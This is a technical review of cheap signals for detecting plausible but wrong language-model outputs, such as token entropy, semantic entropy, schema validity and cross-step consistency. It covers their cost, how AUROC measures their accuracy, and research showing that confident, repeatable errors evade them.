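# Can cheap signals detect plausible but wrong language-model outputs?

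## Cheap signals and how their accuracy is measured

Many services use a language model to turn a customer's request, written in ordinary language, into a record that a program can carry out. A restaurant customer writes, "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado." The model has to return the order as JSON, a text format that puts each value under a named field, and the restaurant's software acts on whatever it receives. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) gives a case from a benchmark of ordering agents in which the model returned vegan bowls, quantity two, with avocado. The JSON was valid and the quantity was a whole number, but a kitchen that followed the order would put avocado in both bowls and get one of them wrong.

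A plausible but wrong output is well formed and fits its context, but it is incorrect. It can do more harm than a garbled output, which usually stops the program and so gets noticed. A competent check of every output would catch these errors, but few operators have the resources for that at high volume, so most rely on cheap signals. A cheap signal is a quantity that an operator uses at run time to guess whether an output is wrong, and that takes few resources to obtain beyond those used to produce the output. The main ones are the output's uncertainty, the validity of its format, and its consistency with earlier steps.

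### What the signals cost and what access they need

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Token entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely. Operators usually average the entropy over all positions in the output.

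Averaging token probabilities can hide an uncertain token in structured text. Most tokens in a JSON order are brackets and field names that the model can hardly get wrong, so one uncertain digit in the quantity field barely changes the average. Other measures based on the same probabilities focus on the least certain token. *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (2026), for instance, combines an average with the smallest gap in probability between the most likely and second most likely tokens at any position in the output.

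The model computes these probabilities anyway, so the signal requires no extra model computation. Anyone running an open model on their own machines can read them, but a customer of a commercial model depends on the provider's interface. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an interface that returns the log-probability of each output token and of up to five alternatives, which is enough to calculate the gap and approximate the entropy. Access has since become less consistent. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message stating that log-probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models. Another user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the list comes back empty when the request also enforces a JSON schema, which would force an operator to choose between the two. These are users' accounts of one provider's GPT-5 series, and interfaces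 change.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It takes little compute to run, but *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) points out that proprietary interfaces do not expose the hidden states it needs.

An operator with no access to probabilities or activations can ask the same question several times and check whether the answers differ. Semantic entropy, a well-known version of this method, groups the answers by meaning before measuring their spread. Repeated sampling works with any model that accepts a query, but each sample requires another full generation. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* gives 5 to 20 extra samples as the published range, and *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) gives 10 to 40 for methods that aggregate the answers of several sampled chains of reasoning. With ten extra samples,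 an answer takes about eleven times as much computation. That still costs little compared with a human reviewer, but it is far more computation than a token probability requires. A comparison of uncertainty methods that doesn't report the number of samples therefore omits most of the computation involved.

Format validity is whether the output parses and satisfies its declared schema. The schema is a machine-readable list of the required fields, the type of each value and sometimes the permitted values. Checking validity takes one parse and requires only the text and the schema. According to *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a check that runs as code takes microseconds, while a second model acting as judge takes seconds and consumes tokens. The result is yes or no, so there is no threshold to tune. Some providers constrain generation so that the model can hardly produce invalid output. If every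 output is valid, the check can't distinguish between them.

Cross-step consistency matters for agents, which are systems where a model works through a task in several steps and calls tools such as a database lookup. The signal is whether a step or tool result agrees with earlier steps of the same run. Suppose an agent fetches a customer's profile at step two that lists a single payment card, and at step five a tool returns an order paid with a different card. The operator can detect the conflict by comparing the two values, using only the log of the run.

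*Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (Xu, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of faulty tool return. An incomplete return can often be recognized by a missing field or an error message. An inconsistent return is well formed and internally coherent but conflicts with outside information, such as the user's stated intent or an earlier tool return. A silent tool fault occurs when a tool returns a well-formed but wrong or incomplete result and reports no error. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) includes stale and physically impossible results among its examples.

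The comparison takes more compute when the conflict is in meaning. If the customer described the state of an order in a sentence, string matching can't compare that sentence with a status code, so the operator needs a model to read both. Xu and colleagues instead have a model compute how likely the tool's return is, once given only the tool's schema and once given the whole run so far, and compare the two. This method again requires log-probabilities.

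Agreement between steps is easy to confuse with agreement among repeated samples. Ten samples of the bowl order might all put avocado in both bowls. Their agreement would be evidence of low uncertainty, but all ten would contradict the customer. A check for consistency between steps could catch the mistake if the agent had written down "one with avocado, one plain" at an earlier step. In a single-turn exchange, the check could only compare the order with the customer's own sentence.

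### Strong checks

A strong check is a verification that takes substantial time or resources and that the operator treats as decisive, such as a human review, a full test run or a comparison with a trusted reference. For the bowls, a waiter could read the order back to the customer. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between "weak" and "strong" verification, and defines a response as correct if the strong verifier accepts it.

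Calling a strong check "decisive" is a convention, since such checks can fail. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) notes, for example, that a test suite passes if no test covers the damaged part, and that a person cannot audit every action of a fast agent. Measuring a cheap signal against a strong check therefore builds that check's mistakes into the measured accuracy. A second model acting as judge falls between a cheap signal and a strong check. It takes far more compute than a parse and can miss a subtle error, and it counts as a strong check only where the operator treats its verdict as final.

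Strong checks cost too much to run on every output, and the cost multiplies in agents. According to *Not Self-Decidable*, an agent takes many actions per task, several rules may apply to each action, and each rule breaks into separate conditions that someone or something has to settle. A natural response is to run the cheap checks first. *VReAct* (2026), a design for agents, runs a series of structural tests and calls a model judge only when those tests cannot decide. A wrong output that gets through without a strong check is a false acceptance.

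### Recall, false alarms, precision and AUROC

Measuring a cheap signal's accuracy means treating it as a detector of wrong outputs. Most signals produce a number, and the operator picks a threshold and flags every output beyond it. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as how uncertainty is used in practice to detect hallucinations, the field's usual word for false or unsupported statements by a model.

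Recall is the share of wrong outputs that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, defines precision and recall in the same way. An operator can nearly always raise recall by loosening the threshold, but this also raises more false alarms and so wastes more checks. Google's teaching material on machine learning recommends prioritizing recall when a missed case is worse than a false alarm.

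Each of these figures holds for only one threshold. To compare signals without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to loose. Google's *Classification* interprets the area as a probability, which for error detection is the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong output as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect signal scores 1.0, and random guessing scores 0.5.

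The AUROC compares pairs, so it doesn't account for how rare errors are. Google recommends it for comparing models on roughly balanced data. But correct answers often far outnumber wrong ones, so *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, also reports the area under the precision–recall curve. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses the rejection–accuracy curve, which is closer to what an operator wants to know because it shows how accurate the remaining outputs are as the operator rejects more of the uncertain ones.

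### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. Half of the errors are unstable: the model spread its probability over several answers and would often answer differently if asked again. The other half are confident errors, wrong answers to which the model gives high probability or which it repeats when sampled again. An uncertainty signal with a fixed threshold produces these flags:

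| Outputs | Number | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable errors | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Confident errors | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Correct outputs | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| All outputs | 1,000 | 125 | 12.5% |

The signal flags 125 of 1,000 outputs, and 85 of those are wrong, a precision of 68%. The full set contains 200 wrong outputs, so the signal's recall is 42.5%. Of the 875 unflagged outputs, 115 are wrong, an error rate of 13.1%, compared with 20% among all outputs.

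An operator who can run only 125 strong checks would find about 85 errors by checking the flagged outputs, compared with about 25 by checking outputs at random. If errors were ten times rarer, with 10 of each kind among 1,000 outputs, the same rates would yield eight or nine true flags and 49 false ones. Precision would drop below 15% even though the signal had not changed.

Confident errors made up half of all errors before the check and make up 95 of the 115 that remain after it. The signal flags five of them, or 5%, which is also the share of correct outputs it flags. At this threshold, it therefore distinguishes confident errors from correct outputs no better than random flagging at the same rate.

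A detector's error rate is also easy to misread because it can be defined in two ways. The 13.1% is the share of unflagged outputs that are wrong. Kiyani and colleagues define the rate of incorrect acceptance as the share of wrong outputs that the system accepts, which for the same detector is 57.5% (115 of 200).

### How a good AUROC can hide a blind spot

Suppose that the signal ranks an unstable error above a correct output 95% of the time, and a confident error above a correct output 50% of the time. An error drawn at random is equally likely to be of either kind, so the AUROC over all errors is the average of the two, 0.725. In general it is the average of the separate values, weighted by how common each kind of error is:

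AUROC(all) = w × AUROC(unstable) + (1 − w) × AUROC(confident),

where w is the share of errors that are unstable. Now let 90% of the errors in a benchmark be unstable. The AUROC becomes 0.905, which looks like a strong detector, and on every tenth error the signal is still a coin flip. At a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate, its recall on confident errors would be about 5%. To catch 80% of them, the operator would have to flag about 80% of the correct outputs as well. If confident errors looked even surer than correct answers, recall on them would fall lower still, and a large enough majority of easy errors would cover that too.

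*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how an overall recall or AUROC can hide poor detection of a smaller group of cases. A single label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour, and the larger groups can dominate the overall figure. The paper recommends measuring performance on each subset. For language models, this means sorting errors by kind and reporting recall for each. It also means that an AUROC from one benchmark need not carry over to a system with a different mix of errors. An operator who sends only flagged outputs to a strong check cannot discover that mix, because confident errors mostly go unflagged. Estimating how many there are requires strong checks on some of the unflagged outputs.

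### Four views and three questions

Researchers disagree about how much confident errors matter and whether any cheap signal can detect them. The survey of uncertainty methods represents the view that models tend to produce false answers when they are unsure, which makes uncertainty the natural signal to use. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) instead support the view that confident, repeatable errors are the ones to worry about and that average scores conceal them. Work such as *Look Before You Leap* suggests that a cheap check has to compare the output with something outside the model, such as the current contents of a file or a written rule. Kiyani and colleagues require only that the signal can sort outputs into those to accept, those to reject and those to verify, even if it cannot establish that an output is correct.

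These views differ on three questions. The first is whether a valid format shows anything about the content. A schema is an outside reference of a sort, but the order for two avocado bowls satisfied it. The second is whether disagreement between steps exposes a faulty tool result, or whether the agent carries on from the fault. The third is whether adaptive selection beats a fixed strategy, such as checking everything, nothing or a random share, for the same money. Adaptive selection decides for each output whether to verify it and which check to use.

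## The view that uncertain outputs are the wrong ones

A language model has to produce a next word even when its training text gives little basis for choosing one. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) use two unfinished sentences in *SelfCheckGPT* to explain how this leads to errors. After "Lionel Messi is a", the model gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one, because Messi probably appeared many times in its training text. After "John Smith is a", the probabilities are nearly flat across professions. The model still outputs one, which is likely to be false even though the finished sentence reads as well as the one about Messi.

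Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a medical example in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. When asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D, even with identical instructions. The two answers differ by one letter, and a reader who doesn't know the drug would accept either. Asking the question several times could expose the inconsistency.

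Uncertainty is also practical to use, because an operator can compute it without a reference answer, labelled examples of errors or knowledge of the subject. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a detector trained on labelled errors works only as long as future errors resemble the old ones. The case for uncertainty rests on the empirical premise that most errors occur where the model lacks the answer. If the model has firmly learned a wrong answer, its probabilities look the same as they would for a right one.

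### Three signals from token probabilities

Suppose an output has J tokens, and the model gave probability pⱼ to the token it produced at position j. The mean negative log-probability is

−(1/J) Σⱼ log pⱼ.

A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 nats and one with probability 0.1 adds 2.30 nats. This signal depends only on the tokens the model produced.

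Token entropy, −Σ p log p over all possible next tokens, takes in the alternatives as well.

The margin at position j is the gap between the two likeliest tokens,

mⱼ = pⱼ(likeliest) − pⱼ(second likeliest),

and here a small value indicates doubt.

Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give an example of a single token position. In the sentence "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates", the model assigns "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1. The entropy is 0.90 nats, the margin is 0.3, and the negative log-probability of "raise" is 0.51. Each word would give the sentence a different meaning, so in this case the spread does reflect doubt about a fact.

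Uncertainty about the next token often doesn't mean that the answer is wrong. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that a model may split its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", which give the same answer. Suppose each opening word has a probability of one half. The first token then has a negative log-probability of 0.69, an entropy of 0.69 and a margin of zero. A model that splits its probability evenly between "Paris" and "Rome" as its first word produces the same three values. All three signals are computed from token probabilities, so they can't distinguish a choice between two phrasings from a choice between two cities. Kuhn and colleagues also tried a margin-based signal and found that it predicted correctness poorly.

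Longer sentences also come out less probable, even when nothing in them is doubtful, because a sentence's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Dividing by J removes this effect, but it assumes that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. Kuhn and colleagues found that the correction mattered a good deal on a dataset with answers of mixed length and made no difference on one where nearly all answers were a word or a short phrase.

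### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy removes doubt about wording by measuring the spread over meanings. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, with enough randomness that the model can give different ones.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which is to say that if either is true, the other must be true as well.
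3. Add up the probability of each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

A separate model takes the question and two answers as input and classifies whether one answer entails the other. It needs the question because the word "Paris" entails nothing on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." The program compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group, since all members share a meaning.

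Suppose a model answers the question "In what year did the museum open?" ten times. Seven answers give 1897 in various phrasings, two give 1879 and one gives 1901.

| Meaning | Answers | Share p | −p log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1897 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| 1879 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| 1901 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.802 |

The semantic entropy is about 0.80 nats. If all ten answers had agreed on the year, it would be zero. If no two sentences were worded identically, entropy over the exact sentences would be 2.30 nats in both cases, so it would not show whether the answers agreed.

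The score measures how spread out the answers are, which is related to the chance of error but not the same. If the ten answers had split evenly between two years, the entropy would be 0.69 nats, lower than in the example, even though each year would have only five samples, compared with seven for the most common answer in the example. Ten samples can also miss a rare answer. An answer that the model gives 5% of the time will be missing from a set of ten samples about 60% of the time.

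The table uses counts, which require only the text of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues call this the discrete variant and propose it for cases when a model's probabilities are unavailable. The standard version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, the answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if they count as three answers and 0.33 if the first two count as one.

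Grouping answers by meaning introduces its own errors. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 pairs of answers by hand, their entailment model matched the labels in 93% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset. Farquhar and colleagues report a false alarm caused by such an error. A language model was asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The entailment model put the year and the full date in separate groups, which raised the uncertainty score even though the answer was right.

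### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on open models from the OPT family with up to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, which the model had to answer from memory, and about 8,000 questions from CoQA, which come with a passage that contains the answer. The model produced ten samples per question. An answer counted as correct if it overlapped enough with the reference answer. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA.

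Sampled answers varied more in meaning when the model was wrong. On trivia questions that it got wrong, ten samples contained 3.9 different meanings on average, compared with 1.9 on questions it got right. Counting meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79, nearly as good as the full method. On CoQA, where the model answered 82% of the questions correctly, the averages were much closer, at 1.8 and 1.3, and counting alone reached only 0.66.

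Manakul and colleagues studied longer text, using 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about individual people, written by GPT-3, at the time a leading closed model. Human annotators judged the accuracy of each of the 1,908 sentences. The method generates 20 more passages from the same prompt and checks whether they support each sentence of the original. The passages should agree if the model has learned the facts about a person, and contradict one another if it is making up details. The most accurate of five ways to make the comparison was prompting a language model to judge whether each sampled passage supported the sentence.

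The figures are areas under the precision–recall curve, so they are not directly comparable with an AUROC. The best variant scored 93.4 out of 100 at finding false sentences, and GPT-3's own mean negative log-probability scored 83.2. A random ranking would have scored 73.0, because 73% of the sentences were false, so both scores are less impressive than they look. A harder version of the test excluded entirely invented passages, and the task was to find only the seriously false sentences in the rest. A random ranking scored 29.7 on this version, the token probabilities 38.9 and the best variant 53.2. Repeated sampling still did clearly better than token probabilities, but it left many false sentences mixed in with true ones.

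The paper by Farquhar and colleagues, published in *Nature*, is the broadest of the three. It covers five datasets (trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, search queries and school mathematics) and six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of dataset and model, and stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691. Showing the model its sampled alternatives and asking for the probability that its answer is true scored 0.698.

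For longer text, Farquhar and colleagues used 21 short biographies written by GPT-4. They split each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. Working claim by claim matters because two samples of a whole biography can differ just by covering different parts of a life. The discrete variant ranked the 150 claims better than the two methods that asked GPT-4 to assess a claim directly. But once the system had rejected the most suspect 20% of claims, one of those two methods was slightly more accurate on the rest.

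### The restriction to arbitrary errors

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if an irrelevant detail, such as the random seed, can change it. They exclude errors that a model repeats because its training data contained them, false statements that training has rewarded, and systematic failures of reasoning. They think these errors have different causes and need separate treatment.

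Their AUROC nevertheless counts every wrong answer, including kinds the method was not built to find, so they describe it as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also infer from it that confabulations make up a large part of models' errors.

A calculation supports that inference for their tests. Suppose semantic entropy ranks repeated errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.5) and arbitrary errors perfectly (AUROC 1.0). An overall AUROC of 0.79 then requires 58% of the errors to be arbitrary. The method is surely less than perfect on arbitrary errors, so the share has to be higher.

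The 58% describes models that answer from memory. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages that accompany some of the datasets to make the questions harder and induce confabulations. With the passages supplied, recent models made too few mistakes to study. Many commercial systems do supply the model with documents or database records, so missing knowledge probably explains a smaller share of their errors.

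### Lowering the cost

Ten extra samples per answer are too many for most high-volume services. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) get more information out of each sample. With two samples, the count-based score is zero if the answers agree and 0.69 if they differ, so every question on which the samples agree looks equally safe.

Their Bayesian estimator starts with a prior distribution over the unknown probabilities of the possible meanings and updates it with each sample. It also uses the probability of each sampled sentence, because a meaning must be at least as probable as all the sampled sentences that express it combined. If the first answer has a probability of 0.95, all other meanings together have at most 0.05, so the entropy must be low. If the first answer has a probability of 0.05, the entropy could still be low or high, so more samples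 are worth drawing. The estimator stops sampling when the variance of its estimate falls below a limit that the operator sets, so difficult questions receive more samples than easy ones.

Ciosek and colleagues' method needed on average 41% fewer samples than the original method to reach the same AUROC, so about six extra samples would replace the ten in the earlier example. The gain is largest when there are few samples. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.74 with two samples, compared with 0.67 for the count-based version, and 0.76 compared with 0.73 with five. The method requires the probabilities of whole answers, which many closed models don't provide. It also requires a small set of training questions, 200 per dataset in these tests, to estimate how many different meanings the answers to a question usually have.

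A cheaper option is to generate one answer and make better use of its token entropies. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, argue that an average discards useful information about the rest of the distribution. Their Calibrated Entropy Score starts from a reference collection of token entropies, ideally from answers known to be correct. For any entropy value h, let F₀(h) be the share of the collection at or below h. The score of a new answer is

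√(F₀(mean entropy) × F₀(highest entropy)).

If an answer's mean entropy exceeds 80% of the reference values and its highest entropy exceeds 95% of them, the score is √(0.80 × 0.95), or about 0.87. Either general uncertainty across the answer or a single very uncertain token can therefore raise the score.

Villani and colleagues compared the token entropies of right and wrong answers for ten models on eight datasets. The two distributions differed in shape in all 80 combinations, even after subtracting the difference in their means. But the typical difference was small, and each combination pooled the tokens of 500 answers, so even a slight difference would be statistically significant. The table gives average AUROCs over the eight datasets for two of the models, computed from the paper's figures.

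| Method | Answers needed | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized entropy | 1 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Calibrated Entropy Score | 1 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy, from probabilities | several | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy, from counts | several | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The new score barely improves on an ordinary length-normalized average. Both single-answer methods did at least as well here as semantic entropy, which takes several times as much compute, and this finding is more useful to an operator. The results call for caution because the same 500 answers were used both to build the reference collection and to test the score, and a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, labeled which answers were wrong. All the answers were also short, and the score works less well on outputs of fewer than ten tokens.

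Probes take even less computation to run, but they require access to the model's activations. They differ in what they learn to predict. According to Ciosek and colleagues, the semantic entropy probes that Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024 are meant to predict whether semantic entropy would be high, without drawing the samples. Such a probe can save nearly all of the computation that sampling requires, but if it predicts semantic entropy accurately, it will also miss the errors that semantic entropy misses.

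A probe can instead learn from answers labelled right or wrong, so it may also find repeated errors. Farquhar and colleagues trained one on the model's final hidden state, and it averaged an AUROC of 0.687, about 0.10 below semantic entropy. Its accuracy fell further when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions. Villani and colleagues tested a version on Llama-3-8B, and it was the best of all methods on five of the eight datasets. Its AUROC was 0.86 on TriviaQA but only 0.56 on a set of school mathematics problems. Such a probe looks worthwhile where an operator has labelled data from the same task and can keep it up to date.

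### Newer models and closed interfaces

The early results come from models that are now several generations old, but semantic entropy still works fairly well on newer small and mid-sized open models. Ciosek and colleagues included Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and a 2025 Mistral model with 24 billion in their tests, and their estimator scored between 0.69 and 0.88 on four datasets using five samples. Its lead over simpler signals varied widely. For the Mistral model, the estimator scored 0.69 on TriviaQA and 0.88 on mathematics problems, while the log-probability of a single answer scored 0.67 and 0.65.

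Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, also found that extra samples helped little in one setting. They tried to predict which mathematics problems the open model Qwen3-4B could solve in at least one of five attempts. They evaluated the predictions with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the two classes and averages the results. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76, semantic entropy over five answers 0.75, and agreement among five answers 0.78. The target was whether the model could solve a problem, which differs slightly from whether a given answer is wrong.

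Semantic entropy did much worse on the closed model GPT-4o-mini. Its AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.65 across the eight datasets in the table above, compared with 0.79 in 2024. One possible reason is that GPT-4o-mini repeats its mistakes more consistently than Llama 2 did, which would leave less disagreement to measure. But the two papers also differ in how they labelled errors and in part of their data, and neither varied these factors separately. The ranking of methods also differed between the papers. In 2024, grouping by meaning added 0.10 to the AUROC of plain entropy, whereas for GPT-4o-mini the plain average was ahead by about the same amount.

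Closed interfaces limit the choice further, because most frontier models do not consistently provide token probabilities, according to *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026). Besides repeated sampling, Pesaranghader and Li describe a workaround in which an open model reads the finished text and its probabilities are used instead. This takes little compute, but it measures the open model's uncertainty rather than that of the model that wrote the text. When Manakul and colleagues tried it on GPT-3's passages, the mean negative log-probability from an open LLaMA model scored 75.4, hardly better than the 73.0 of a random ranking, while GPT-3's own probabilities scored 83.2. Entropy from the LLaMA model did better, at 80.8, but other open models came close to random.

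Repeated sampling avoids this problem and may not need many samples. When Manakul and colleagues cut the number of extra passages from 20 to 4 in the same experiments, the correlation between their best method's scores and human judgments of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. However, those passages averaged under 200 tokens, and agents produce far longer outputs.

Oh and colleagues consider repeated sampling too computationally demanding for agents that work through many turns. They tested signals that require less computation on agents handling simulated customer requests in retail and telecommunications, using GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5. Token log-probabilities and entropy, averaged over a whole run, predicted failure with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.66. The agent's stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.69. In one of the four settings, the agent succeeded on 96.5% of tasks,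 so that result depends on very few failures. These figures describe entire tasks, in which one bad step can cause failure despite many confident ones, so they are weaker evidence of how well the same signals would predict whether a single answer is wrong.

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so sampling methods need more compute. If each chain takes 5,000 tokens, ten extra samples take 50,000. Token-level uncertainty averaged over the whole output mostly reflects the chain, where much of the uncertainty may be about how to phrase or order the steps. The average over the final answer alone may be low whether the answer is right or wrong, because the chain has usually stated the result already and the model only has to copy it. Semantic entropy over the final answers avoids both problems with averaging in principle, because each sample contains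 a new chain that can reach a different answer. The AUROCs from 2023 and 2024 come from models that answered directly, so they don't measure how well this works for reasoning models.

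## The view that the errors that matter are confident and repeatable

Token entropy, the margin and semantic entropy measure how concentrated a model's probabilities are, and those probabilities can be just as concentrated when the answer is false as when it is true. These signals therefore detect errors only to the extent that the probabilities are less concentrated when the model is wrong.

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B correctly gave "polar bear" as the national animal of Greenland, but answered "Arctic fox" when they added an instruction to be truthful and accurate. Suppose an operator samples ten answers with that instruction and all ten are "Arctic fox". The semantic entropy is then zero, as it would be for ten answers of "polar bear". More samples would only give a better estimate of a distribution concentrated on the wrong answer.

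### Errors that repeat in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors of this kind from the rest. For each question that a model got wrong, they sampled 15 more answers from the model. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer, and inconsistent otherwise. They built test sets with equal numbers of each kind and measured how well several signals ranked the errors above correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets, one of science questions and one of trivia.

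| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Model's own verdict on its answer | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from how these errors are defined. An error counts as self-consistent only if its samples agree, so new samples will usually agree too, while some correct answers vary. The other rows are better evidence because their signals weren't used to select the errors. Token probabilities did little better than chance, and sometimes worse. Probes lost accuracy but remained useful.

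The size of the self-consistent group depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness the model uses. Tan and colleagues used 0.5, which squares the token probabilities and rescales them. A model that splits its probability 80 to 20 between two one-word answers at temperature 1 would give the likelier answer 94% of the time at temperature 0.5. The probability that all 15 samples match that answer would be about 40% at temperature 0.5, but below 4% at temperature 1. Some self-consistent errors would therefore look uncertain at a higher temperature.

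The problem may be more visible in larger models. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes 100 inconsistent errors and 20 self-consistent ones, and a large model makes 30 and 20. If a signal has an AUROC of 0.90 on inconsistent errors and 0.50 on self-consistent ones for both models, its overall AUROC is 0.83 for the small model and 0.74 for the large one. Such a shift would be consistent with the low scores on GPT-4o-mini, but Tan and colleagues tested only open models.

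### Confident errors about things the model knows

A model may be confident in a wrong answer because it has learned something false. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, set those cases aside and looked for confident errors on questions that the model can answer. Their procedure has three steps:

1. The model answers the question six times after seeing three examples. One answer always takes the likeliest next token, and the other five are random samples. The model counts as knowing the fact only if all six answers match the reference exactly.
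2. The researchers put a different text before the question and record whether the answer becomes wrong. In the "Child" version, a pupil asks for help with a big school project. The "Alice-Bob" version describes two students taking a hard test, says that guessing is better than leaving a blank, and contains deliberate spelling mistakes.
3. They measure the model's certainty in the wrong answer by the probability of its first token, the margin at that token, and semantic entropy.

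They call an error that passes all three steps CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". An answer counts as "certain" if it scores above a threshold, chosen to minimize the total number of wrong answers above it and correct answers below it in a sample with equal numbers of wrong and correct answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors remained above this threshold, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. The open models tested came from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families and had 7 to 27 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a set of search queries.

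Any threshold on an imperfect signal leaves some errors on the wrong side, so this share doesn't prove that confident errors are a separate kind. Simhi and colleagues therefore tested whether the same questions caused confident errors under both prompts. With certainty measured by token probability, the overlap (questions in both sets as a share of questions in either) was 18% to 36%, compared with 3% to 13% for random sets of errors of equal size. Some extra overlap is unsurprising, because a small change of prompt is less likely to change a high-probability answer. Still, these errors tend to recur, so an operator can't rely on a slightly different prompt to reveal them.

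*HACK* classifies these and other errors by whether the model has learned the right answer and whether it gives the wrong one with certainty.

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Lacks the right answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

CHOKE is now called certainty misalignment. Simhi and colleagues tested it with 56 more ordinary prompts and had people confirm that the prompts sounded neutral. Models were certain in 9% to 43% of the errors they made despite knowing the answer.

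They also checked whether the six-answer test measures knowledge. They computed the average difference between a model's internal activations on correct and on wrong answers, then added that difference to the activations while the model was answering. This adds no new facts, so it should help only if the model already knows the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer, compared with 5% to 7% of other errors. The test therefore seems to separate two kinds of error, although the intervention left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

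The 9% to 43% is a share of a small group of errors. Mistral-7B answered 64.6% of the TriviaQA questions correctly in all six attempts, and the realistic prompts caused wrong answers on 4.9% of those, or 3.2% of all questions. Measured by token probability, 17.6% of these errors were certain, or 0.6% of all questions. The model gave no correct answer in six attempts on another 31.8% of the questions. Certainty misalignment therefore makes up less than 2% of its errors, and the same calculation for Natural Questions gives a similar figure.

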